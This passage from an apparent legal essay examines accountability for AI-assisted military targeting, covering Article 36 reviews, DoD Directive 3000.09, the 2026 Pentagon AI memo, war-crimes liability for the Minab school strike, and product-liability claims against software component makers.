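Reviewers who examine the use also ask where the army will deploy the system. In a second region, only 5 vehicles in 10,000 are military. The detector flags almost all of these 5, along with 200 civilian vehicles. The module then nominates about 4 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so only 18% of its nominations are right. The code is the same in both regions, but military vehicles are rarer in the second, so error rates that were acceptable in the first produce a list of mostly civilian vehicles.

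| What the reviewers examine | Share of nominations that are right | What they could require |
|---|---|---|
| The module, with its own test certificate | 68% | Confirmation by an officer |
| The assembled system, before retraining | 30% | Retraining and another joint test |
| The retrained system in the second region | 18% | A second source for every target, or no use there |

An update can also undo an approval, because improving one component can make the whole system more dangerous. Suppose the detector's maker delivers a version that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles instead of 2%. The update removes the easy mistakes, and the ones that remain tend to be harder for the recommendation module to catch too, so it passes half of them. In the first region, the chain now nominates about 50 civilian vehicles instead of 20, and the share of correct nominations falls from 68% to 46%.

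A new data source can have the same effect, because the module may count one report twice. The American target database would probably have escaped review under any reading of Article 36, since it was decades old. But its connection to Maven was new, and reviewers of that connection could have asked what the software would do with an entry that nobody had confirmed for years.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the interaction of sensors, classifiers and interfaces as one reason users cannot understand a system's output. It also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

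States differ on when a change requires another review. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a new review. Britain also reviews equipment that another state's forces already use. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Buchan objects to continuous review and would require another only after a material change. Reducing a drone's weight to save fuel wouldn't count, but altering defensive software so that it can attack an enemy's network would.

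His test works well for changes of function, but the improved detector has the same function as before. A strict reading of "material" could exempt it from a new review, although it more than doubled the number of civilian vehicles on the list. But if five suppliers each deliver an update every month, the system changes 60 times a year, too often for any legal office to write a full review each time. The reviewers could instead set a limit in the original approval, such as a minimum share of correct nominations in a joint test. Engineers would repeat that test after every update and before any move to a new region, and the lawyers would review the system again whenever the result fell below the limit.

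### Directive 3000.09 and the January memo

The United States also checks autonomous weapons under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to an unofficial copy of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or surroundings can require a new approval.

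The directive exempts several groups from this senior review, including weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon can qualify even if software found, tracked and ranked the targets first. A chain that ends with a person selecting the target can therefore avoid the senior review, however little that person adds.

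Little is known about how the senior review works in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. By 2023 officials would not comment on particular weapons, though one said that the process had started. Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A provision in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

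On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said this memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The memo's public text (Department of War, 2026) does not support that reading, since it never mentions Directive 3000.09, human judgment or legal review. It refers to a classified annex, which could contain more. But in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which suggests that it survived, since the order would have made little sense if Hegseth had already abolished the directive's central rule.

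Human Rights Watch nonetheless had good reason to worry, because the memo can weaken reviews without repealing anything. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that are not in statute. The directive is a policy, and the United States also treats its weapons reviews as policy, so as written, the memo would let the board waive either one. The memo doesn't list legal review among the obstacles to remove, but it does list testing and certification, which produce the evidence that reviewers need. The board cannot waive the law of war itself. Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

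The memo's timetable makes the composition problem worse. Hegseth wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wants systems designed so that outside companies can replace components without the main contractor's help. Such designs free the military from dependence on one supplier, but they also leave the integrator, the natural candidate to run the joint test, out of some changes. He also demanded contracts that allow "any lawful use", which affects what suppliers can refuse.

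Trump's June national security memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked what would protect American troops from bad targeting recommendations as well as from autonomous weapons, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* was still discussing what the update should contain. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

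An annual review suits a technology that changes this quickly. An update could close the gap for decision support by requiring reviewers to consider what the operator actually contributes, but it could also shorten the testing that every later approval relies on. A U.S. Senate committee approved rules on the subject in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

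### The talks in Geneva

Governments discussed these systems in two sets of United Nations talks in 2026. The older one, a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has dealt with autonomous weapons since 2016. It met in March, when Human Rights Watch urged governments to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The group operates by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Its mandate led up to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

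A treaty from this group might not cover a recommendation module, because the group's mandate concerns autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun explain that extending the group's work to decision support would draw on a decade of expertise but could also make the discussion too broad, because armies use decision support for everything from supply to planning campaigns.

The second set of talks covered military AI more broadly. The General Assembly called for these informal exchanges in a December 2025 resolution, and they took place in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch asked governments to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews and auditing, and called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

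The moratorium has little chance while American commanders credit AI with the pace of their campaign in Iran. Common practices for reviews are more realistic. France proposed in 2020 that states exchange information about their review procedures, and in 2022 six states including the United States, Britain and Australia proposed a list of good practices. Sharing procedures and good practices would not reveal secrets about particular weapons, and it could settle practical points, such as whether reviewers see the results of joint tests. As of early December 2026, neither set of talks had brought a new binding treaty into force, so whether many of these systems need a review still depends on the disputed wording of Article 36.

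### What a reviewer answers for

A reviewer who approves a system states that it can be used lawfully under certain conditions. Approval does not make a later strike lawful, and the commander still has to verify the target. Article 36 places the duty to review on states. A state party that fields a new weapon without a review breaches the treaty even if the weapon never harms anyone, but the article sets no penalty for the official who should have done the review.

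Like a tester, a reviewer has a moral duty to find faults before other people rely on the system. If the reviewer of the truck detector noticed that the test included no water tankers but approved the detector without conditions, the reviewer would share the blame for the family's death with the manager who cut the testing short. Even if the manager had deleted any mention of the gap from the test report, a careful reviewer would have asked which civilian vehicles the testers had tried.

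Suppose instead that the reviewer required a second look at any truck seen after dark. Like a warning from the integrator, this condition shifts blame to the officer only if the officer is told about it. An expert meeting in 2023 stressed that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved an autonomous weapon. The reviewer's job therefore includes passing on the limits, not just recording them in a classified file.

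A lawyer cannot properly review a new language model with only a few days, no engineer to consult and superiors who regard testing as an obstacle. That lawyer can still refuse to sign, or can write down what nobody has tested. After a wrongful strike, investigators can then learn from the review file what the state knew about the system's weaknesses before anyone died.

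## Who in the chain can be convicted?

A state is responsible for what all its agencies did, but a criminal court judges each person on what that person did and knew. A kill chain tends to divide the act and the knowledge between different people. The American analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed did not attack anyone, and the officer who approved the strike may never have heard of the analyst's note. A court cannot convict either of them by combining the analyst's knowledge with the officer's act.

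Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about shelling, prison camps and poison gas.

### Meaning to hit a civilian

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A separate offence covers buildings dedicated to education. For an attack on a civilian object, prosecutors must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its target was not a military objective, that the accused *intended* a civilian object to be the target, and that the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. They don't have to prove that the missile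 hit anything.

Intention is usually the hardest of these to prove. The officer who ordered the strike on the tanker directed an attack at a civilian vehicle, but he thought it was a launcher, so he did not intend to attack a civilian object. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it removes the required intention. The article doesn't explicitly require the mistake to be reasonable. Judges may disbelieve an officer because no sensible person could have made the mistake, but if they believe him, they have to acquit.

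Failing to take precautions is not a crime in itself under the Statute. Rona, who worked on the court's definitions of crimes as a lawyer for the ICRC, writes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters deliberately left it out because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishment. The breach that made Eritrea liable for the deaths at the Ayder school would therefore not be enough to convict a pilot.

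Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is also a war crime. The Lavender strikes, which reportedly had an allowance of civilian deaths for each junior militant, fit this offence better than Minab does, because the planners there would have expected few civilian deaths or none.

### Is recklessness enough?

Some officers are unsure whether the truck is a launcher, suspect that it might be a tanker, and fire anyway. Courts disagree about whether this recklessness is enough for a war crime.

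The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought recklessness could be enough to convict. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, traces this approach to a 1998 judgment, about a prison camp, that allowed judges to infer intention from an excessive risk. In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", the word that Additional Protocol I uses. Antonio Cassese, the tribunal's first president, thought a court could convict someone who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, even if that person doesn't want any of them to die. The ICRC's study of customary law also counts recklessness as enough.

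Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC's appeals judges interpreted in 2014 as requiring virtual certainty. An officer who relies on the recommendation module's test certificate knows that about one nomination in three is wrong, but that is far from virtual certainty about any particular nomination.

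| What the person who ordered the attack had in mind | Yugoslavia tribunal's approach | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the truck was a tanker | Guilty | Guilty |
| Saw a serious risk that it was a tanker, and fired without looking | Guilty, if the risk was high and unjustified | Not guilty |
| Never considered the risk, though a careful officer would have | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
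| Checked as well as possible and was still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The two rules can coexist because the Statute governs trials at the ICC and does not replace customary law. But the Yugoslavia tribunal has closed, so the result now depends largely on which court hears the case and which statute it applies. Kumar points out that in American military law "willfully" generally means deliberately, so recklessness would not be enough there.

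### Operators and targeteers

The crew that fires a cruise missile normally has coordinates and an order. Rona thinks a crew member would be guilty only if they knew the order was unlawful, or if it was "manifestly unlawful", like an order to kill prisoners. An order to strike coordinates next to a naval base is not manifestly unlawful.

The targeteer who builds the file is at greater risk of conviction, because he or she is more likely to see evidence that the target is wrong. Suppose a targeteer opens a recent photograph, sees a playground, and submits the file anyway because correcting it would delay the list by a day. The officer who approves the target is innocent, but the targeteer could still be the perpetrator, because the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is not guilty.

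Ordinary cases are less clear. The officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names knew that about one name in ten was wrong. A 10% risk falls well short of virtual certainty, so the Rome Statute would probably not cover these officers. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, a court would have to decide whether 10% is a high risk and whether anything justified taking it. The accusation of recklessness is stronger against the commanders who adopted the list without requiring better checks than against the junior officers.

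### Commanders

A commander who orders an attack is subject to the same rules as anyone else. A commander can also be convicted under command responsibility, without having ordered anything. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have the offenders punished.

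Command responsibility can apply to a commander who merely should have known about a crime, but only if a subordinate committed one. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. It therefore matters here too whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. If it is, a superior who was merely careless in supervising a reckless targeting officer could be guilty of failing to prevent the officer's crime. If it is not, the officer has committed no war crime, so the superior is not guilty either.

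Joseph Orenstein, analysing Minab for Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, writes that to be liable, a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. That is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. For military commanders, Article 28 uses the lower "should have known" standard, so the law demands somewhat more of generals than he suggests. A defence secretary is a civilian who gives military orders, so lawyers could argue for either test.

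If someone committed a crime at Minab, superiors who learned of it also had a duty to refer the matter to the authorities who could prosecute. The Pentagon ordered an investigation, but Kumar notes that it was an administrative inquiry, which establishes facts and makes recommendations. If such an inquiry finds evidence of a crime, it doesn't fulfill the duty to prosecute.

### Developers and executives

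The rule about committing a crime through an innocent person would also apply to a developer who secretly trained a module to label civilian trucks as launchers. Such cases are presumably rare. For most developers and executives, the realistic accusation is *aiding and abetting*, which means giving help that has a substantial effect on someone else's crime.

In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that had supplied the gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz. The owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, denied knowing that the SS used it to kill people. The court convicted both, and they were hanged. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after its legal adviser asked whether he had any power over the deliveries. The case therefore depended on what each man knew about the customer's use of the product and whether he could have stopped the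 supply, and both questions also matter in a software company.

Courts have since disagreed about how much knowledge is enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal generally required the helper to know that the help assisted a crime, but not to want the crime. In 2013 its appeals judges added that the help must be "specifically directed" at the crime, and acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army chief who had supplied the Bosnian Serb forces. A different panel rejected that requirement the next year. The Rome Statute is stricter and requires that the help be given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. But for people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, knowing what the group intends can be enough.

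An executive who sells targeting software would almost never be guilty under the purpose test, because the executive wants revenue and perhaps victory for the customer, and does not want the software to pick out civilians. An engineer who kept Lavender running while knowing that officers barely checked the names it produced could be guilty under the knowledge test, provided the strikes were themselves crimes.

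That condition protects most people upstream. In the tanker case, the officer's mistake was honest, so the manager who cut the testing short did not commit or aid a war crime. To be convicted over Minab, an employee of Palantir or Anthropic would have to have known that planners were committing or about to commit a crime, and nothing published suggests that anyone knew this. The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not prosecute either company.

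### Do machines widen the gap?

In a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that human warfare already has this responsibility gap. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no crime. A soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions is not guilty either. Heller therefore thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because machines will misidentify fewer targets.

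Bo accepts that the gap exists but disputes the comparison. Nobody keeps good statistics on human targeting errors, so nobody can say whether machines make fewer. Armed forces also mostly use AI in teams with people, and errors by one often cause errors by the other. She describes *forced errors*, in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier parts of the system made it inevitable. An officer who approves a strike on the tanker after the tracker has swapped it with the launcher makes a forced error. Counting it as either a human or a machine error would be arbitrary.

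She also objects to treating the existing gap as inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can see themselves as blameless. The targeting officer feels the commander pressed for a low casualty estimate, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. AI adds more people to this chain.

As a remedy, she proposes that where people mainly supervise software, prosecutors should expect to charge them for failing to supervise it. In her view, courts should consider everyone with some control over the system, including programmers, and ask which risks each person could foresee and understand. Other scholars she cites have raised the possibility that officials who conduct Article 36 reviews could be criminally responsible for a serious failure.

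Heller's comparison is the right one for a state choosing between two ways of fighting, but, like Simpson and Müller's test for autonomous weapons, it should count total deaths and not only error rates. Bo is right about where the fault often lies, but this does not support convictions under the current Rome Statute, because a supervisor who foresees a modest risk is still far from virtually certain that the harm will occur. Her proposal depends on courts or governments accepting recklessness as enough for conviction.

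Scharf and Bazzy would instead adapt the existing doctrines by having courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to train the system, which means ensuring that it is properly designed and tested, and intervene when it goes wrong. The duty to punish would apply to the people behind the system. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, since commanders are liable for what they should have known. Scharf and Bazzy would extend the idea to developers, procurement officers and operators, whom they regard as de facto commanders of different layers of the system.

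They also propose a doctrine of "digital co-perpetrators" for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer both ideas to strict liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove fault.

The proposal's main attraction is that it would reach the manager who cut the testing short. But command responsibility punishes a superior for a subordinate's crime, and Scharf and Bazzy agree that the software has no intentions and so can't commit one. Without a subordinate's crime, the doctrine becomes a new crime of negligently using or supplying a faulty system. Alessandra Spadaro rejects the analogy in the title of a 2023 article, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The doctrine also requires effective control, and a developer who left the company two years ago cannot switch the system off.

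The co-perpetrator idea needs a baseline, because every detector makes some wrongful strikes more likely and others less likely, and a court would have to decide what to compare it with. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to make these changes, but under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must construe crimes strictly and may not extend definitions by analogy. A new offence of reckless deployment, adopted by governments, would be fairer because defendants could know about it in advance.

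### Was Minab a crime?

Lawyers who have analysed Minab largely agree that the United States probably broke the law of war, at least by failing to verify the target, but they disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) discuss the alleged violation separately from accountability. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* covers accountability.

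The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was "clearly identifiable", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and said that the United States had acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) on the news site Antiwar.com. It named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. Amnesty International (2026) had said in March that the strike might have to be investigated as the same crime.

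The legal definition of an indiscriminate attack includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. A school is not a military objective, so even an attack aimed precisely at one could qualify. Rona doubts that the charge fits, because prosecutors normally use it against attackers who don't care what they hit. The mission's finding of recklessness might be evidence of that indifference.

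Perez (2026), in *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, argues on the contrary that the strike was not a war crime because nobody meant to hit a school and international criminal law does not punish negligence here. He adds that if algorithmic errors become frequent, deliberately using a system with known flaws could imply an indirect intent to hit civilians.

| Analysis | Standard applied | View of the planners' state of mind | War crime? |
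|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | Recklessness is enough | Reckless | Reasonable grounds to believe so |
| Bo for the Asser Institute | Recklessness can be enough | They at least accepted the risk | Probably |
| Kumar | Recklessness is enough under international law | Unknown until investigators establish it | Possibly |
| Rona | US War Crimes Act | A mistake after inadequate checks | Yes, under American law |
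| Orenstein | Rome Statute's intent and knowledge | Nobody seems to have known it was a school | Probably not |
| Perez | Intent | A mistake | No |

Much of the disagreement is about the legal standard. Orenstein and Perez could accept every fact the UN mission found and still conclude there was no war crime, because they require intent. Kumar's position is close to that of more than 100 international law experts in the United States, who said in April that the strike could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless.

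Even if recklessness is enough for a conviction, somebody must have been aware of the risk. Bo argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the school was so recognisable that the planners must at least have accepted the risk of hitting civilians. This inference is weak if nobody looked at a recent photograph. The painted walls and the playground would have been visible in one, but a planner who never opened it may have had no suspicion at all. That would be serious negligence, which is not a war crime under any of these standards except on Rona's reading of American law.

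The bypassed warnings are better evidence. CNN reported in July that senior commanders had gone ahead despite alerts about old intelligence. Bo, Orenstein, Kumar and Perez all wrote before that report. Orenstein had written that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. A warning that a file is old is weaker than that, but anyone who reads it learns that the target may have changed.

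The risk a commander accepts depends on how many out-of-date files are on the target list. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alerts flagged 200 of the first 1,000 targets as out of date, and that the commander expected one in 50 of those sites to have become civilian. Each site would have a 2% chance of being civilian, but on average four of the 200 would be, and the chance of at least one would be about 98%. Five analysts could have checked all 200 in a week, at an hour per site.

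A court that accepts recklessness could consider the approval of the whole list, and would then find that harm was nearly certain and that a small team could have prevented it. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor might argue that a 98% chance of harm is close to virtual certainty. The defence would answer that the commander hoped every site was military and did not intend to target any civilian building, and the wording of the offence favours the defence.

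On the public evidence, a court applying the Rome Statute would probably acquit everyone involved in the strike. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict a commander who bypassed the alerts, if prosecutors proved the content of the alerts and that there was time to act on them. The UN mission attributed recklessness to "the US", but prosecutors would still have to identify an individual who was reckless.

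Rona relies instead on the US War Crimes Act, which criminalises violations of certain articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations. One of these articles requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. He argues that a school fits this list and that a failure to take precautions is therefore a crime in American law. A defendant would point out that the article doesn't list schools, and that American courts normally require proof of a guilty mind even when a criminal statute doesn't mention one. Orenstein thinks the Act excludes collateral damage. But that exclusion appears in the Act's provisions on non-international conflicts, such as civil wars, so it would not obviously defeat Rona's argument about a war between states.

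### Dereliction of duty

Orenstein thinks a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic than a war crimes trial. Dereliction is an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either willfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. They do not have to prove what the accused thought was in the building.

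This would remove the main obstacle to a conviction, but prosecutors would still have to tie the failure to a person with a definite duty. It is not publicly known which office was responsible for the database entry. An analyst with far more entries than anyone could check may also have a defence, because the military's manual for courts-martial distinguishes neglect from mere ineptitude. The outcome for the commanders who bypassed the alerts may depend on the rules of the target-development platform. If a regulation required them to verify old intelligence again, they ignored a duty. If the rules let a commander waive the check, approving the list may have been a terrible decision but not an offence under Article 92.

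The article also applies only to uniformed service members, Orenstein notes. That would leave out a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a contractor's engineer and Defense Secretary Hegseth, who cut the civilian-harm staff. The maximum sentences are short for a strike that killed more than a hundred children. Neglect that results in death carries up to 18 months' confinement, and willful dereliction that does so carries up to two years. Such charges must generally be brought within five years.

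The code has no separate list of war crimes, so military prosecutors charge ordinary offences such as murder. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, says that treating targeting decisions as murder or manslaughter is like forcing a square peg through a round hole.

The United States has rarely court-martialed anyone for a mistaken strike. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA punished the people who had supplied the data, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six others. In 2015 an American gunship repeatedly fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, disciplined 16 of them administratively, and said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. In Syria, a UN commission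 found that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions before a strike on a mosque that killed 38 people, but the United States did not accept fault.

### Which court could try the case?

The ICC has no jurisdiction over the Minab strike because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Iran could declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, as Ukraine did before it became a member, and could backdate the declaration to cover the strike. But the court could then also investigate Iranian officials, and the UN mission accused Iran's security forces of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN Security Council could refer the case without Iran's consent, but the United States could veto the referral.

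American courts have the clearest authority. Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration but argues that a later administration could bring charges at any time, because the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty when a victim dies and federal law sets no time limit for capital offences. A presidential pardon could prevent this. In 2019 President Trump pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial for it.

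A pardon does not bind foreign courts. Many countries allow their courts to try foreigners for war crimes committed abroad (universal jurisdiction), and Rona warns that Americans involved in the strike could be prosecuted when they travel. He thinks those who set the policies are at greater risk than those who carried out the attack, especially if prosecutors can connect Hegseth's dismissal of "stupid rules of engagement" to a change in the rules that led to the strike. Prosecutors would also have to overcome claims of immunity for official acts, which are strongest for senior officials still in office.

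The mission's report could help such a case, but it is not binding, and the White House and the State Department have rejected it. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. To convict a commander, a foreign prosecutor would need the alerts, the approval record and testimony about who read them, and the United States controls almost all of that evidence.

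## Can victims sue the maker of a component?

Relatives of people killed in a mistaken strike can try to sue for money even if nobody is charged with a crime. They don't have to prove a guilty mind, and a company may be easier to sue than a government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States over its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. Families who can't sue the armed forces will therefore look to the companies that built the software.

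### When a part is defective

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause. American courts recognise three kinds of defect, and the detector that misidentified the family's water tanker as a launcher could have had any of them.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, for example because the company shipped a corrupted file or the wrong version of the detector. The maker is liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was. A design defect is present in every copy. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A detector trained on more pictures of tankers would be an obvious alternative if such pictures were easy to get. A warning defect exists if the maker does not warn users about a foreseeable danger, for example by not saying that nobody had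 tested the detector on tankers. Claims about design and warnings resemble negligence claims, since the court considers what a reasonable maker would have done.

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 1973 a cargo plane crashed in Alaska while its crew was following a landing chart that a company called Jeppesen had based on a faulty government procedure. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld Jeppesen's liability, treating the chart as a product and noting that the company had been able to detect the error. A company that turns government records into a display of targets is in a similar position, so outside a war, Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for the underlying data might not protect it.

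Component makers benefit from a further rule, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, restated in 1998. The maker is liable if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the component was sound, the maker is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Without this rule, a company that sells valves would need experts on every machine its customers build.

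Suppose a company sells the detector to an integrator. If the training pictures included hardly any tankers, the family could argue that the detector itself was defective, regardless of who built the rest of the system. The blind spot that the detector shares with the recommendation module is a harder case, because each module may be reasonably safe by itself. The family would naturally sue the integrator, which sold the dangerous combination. The detector's maker would be liable only if it had helped to design the combination, perhaps by sending engineers to adjust the detector's threshold to suit the other module. Building a part to the integrator's specification does not count as helping to design the combination.

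The rule gives component makers a reason to avoid helping with the design of the whole system. Engineers who joined a test of the two modules together might discover the blind spot, but if they then helped to redesign the system, they would expose their employer to claims that it could otherwise avoid. The US Supreme Court dealt with a related problem in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where the families of Navy veterans had sued the makers of ship equipment that needed asbestos parts from other suppliers. The Court held that, in maritime law, a manufacturer must warn users if it has reason to know that a part its product requires is likely to make the whole dangerous, and has no reason to think that the users will realise this. A similar rule outside maritime law would require a detector's maker to warn users when it knows that the system needs another module with which the detector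 works badly.

### The escape hatch

Armed forces often approve the design of what they buy, and American law may then protect the maker through the government contractor defence. The defence comes from the case of David Boyle, a Marine copilot whose helicopter crashed off Virginia in 1983 during a training exercise. He survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

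In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that state law cannot make a company liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the design feature in question. Officials may have good reasons to accept a less safe design, and the Federal Tort Claims Act protects such choices from lawsuits. Without the third condition, a supplier would have a reason to hide risks, because it could lose the contract by disclosing them and would not be liable if it kept quiet.

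Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, gave two examples of cases outside the defence. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so it remains liable for leaving the feature out. If an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, the government has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. Justice Brennan, dissenting, feared the defence would protect companies whose plans had received only a "rubber stamp" from an official who might not have noticed the defect.

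Software fits these conditions poorly. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, by Koesters and Lemons, points out that specifications for AI tend to describe what the system should do, not how it should do it. It adds that a system's conformance to its specifications is probabilistic, and that the contractor usually knows more than the customer about how the system can fail.

Suppose the contract asks for a detector that catches at least 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags no more than 2% of civilian ones. In the example with 10,000 vehicles, 9,950 are civilian. If 300 of those are water tankers, and the detector flags 150 of the tankers and 49 of the other civilian vehicles, it wrongly flags 199 civilian vehicles, or 2%. The detector meets the specification even though it wrongly flags half of the tankers.

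The 2% limit resembles the air conditioner's cooling capacity. It does not mention tankers, and the company could have met it while also making the detector safe for them. The company's best reply is that the government agreed to tolerate 199 wrong flags and that this family was in one of those vehicles. That would be a good reply if an official had seen the errors broken down by vehicle type and had accepted them to avoid missing launchers. A single overall figure doesn't show that anyone made that choice.

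The manager who refused further testing may lose the defence under the third condition if he knew about the gap and did not disclose it. But that condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tests its detector on tankers may have nothing to disclose. The defence therefore gives suppliers a reason to avoid thorough testing when officials have approved the details of a design.

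Commercial AI models would probably fail the first condition, because buying one off the shelf is like ordering a helicopter by its model number. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release makes it less likely that an official will study a particular feature before the military uses it. Frequent updates are another problem, because a company relying on the government's approval must show that the approval covered the version in use at the time of the killing.

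### Iran Air 655

Foreign families face a harder barrier than the contractor defence. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued General Electric, RCA and other companies involved in building its Aegis combat system, alleging that design defects had contributed to the crew mistaking the airliner for a fighter. The leading decision on such claims is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

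The judges thought courts could decide some cases about military action. They noted that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ruled against the Navy over two Spanish fishing boats seized in wartime, and that awarding damages afterwards does not require courts to tell commanders how to fight. But the Federal Tort Claims Act preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from combatant activities "during time of war". The court held that this immunity applied to the undeclared naval conflict with Iran, whether or not the crew had been negligent.

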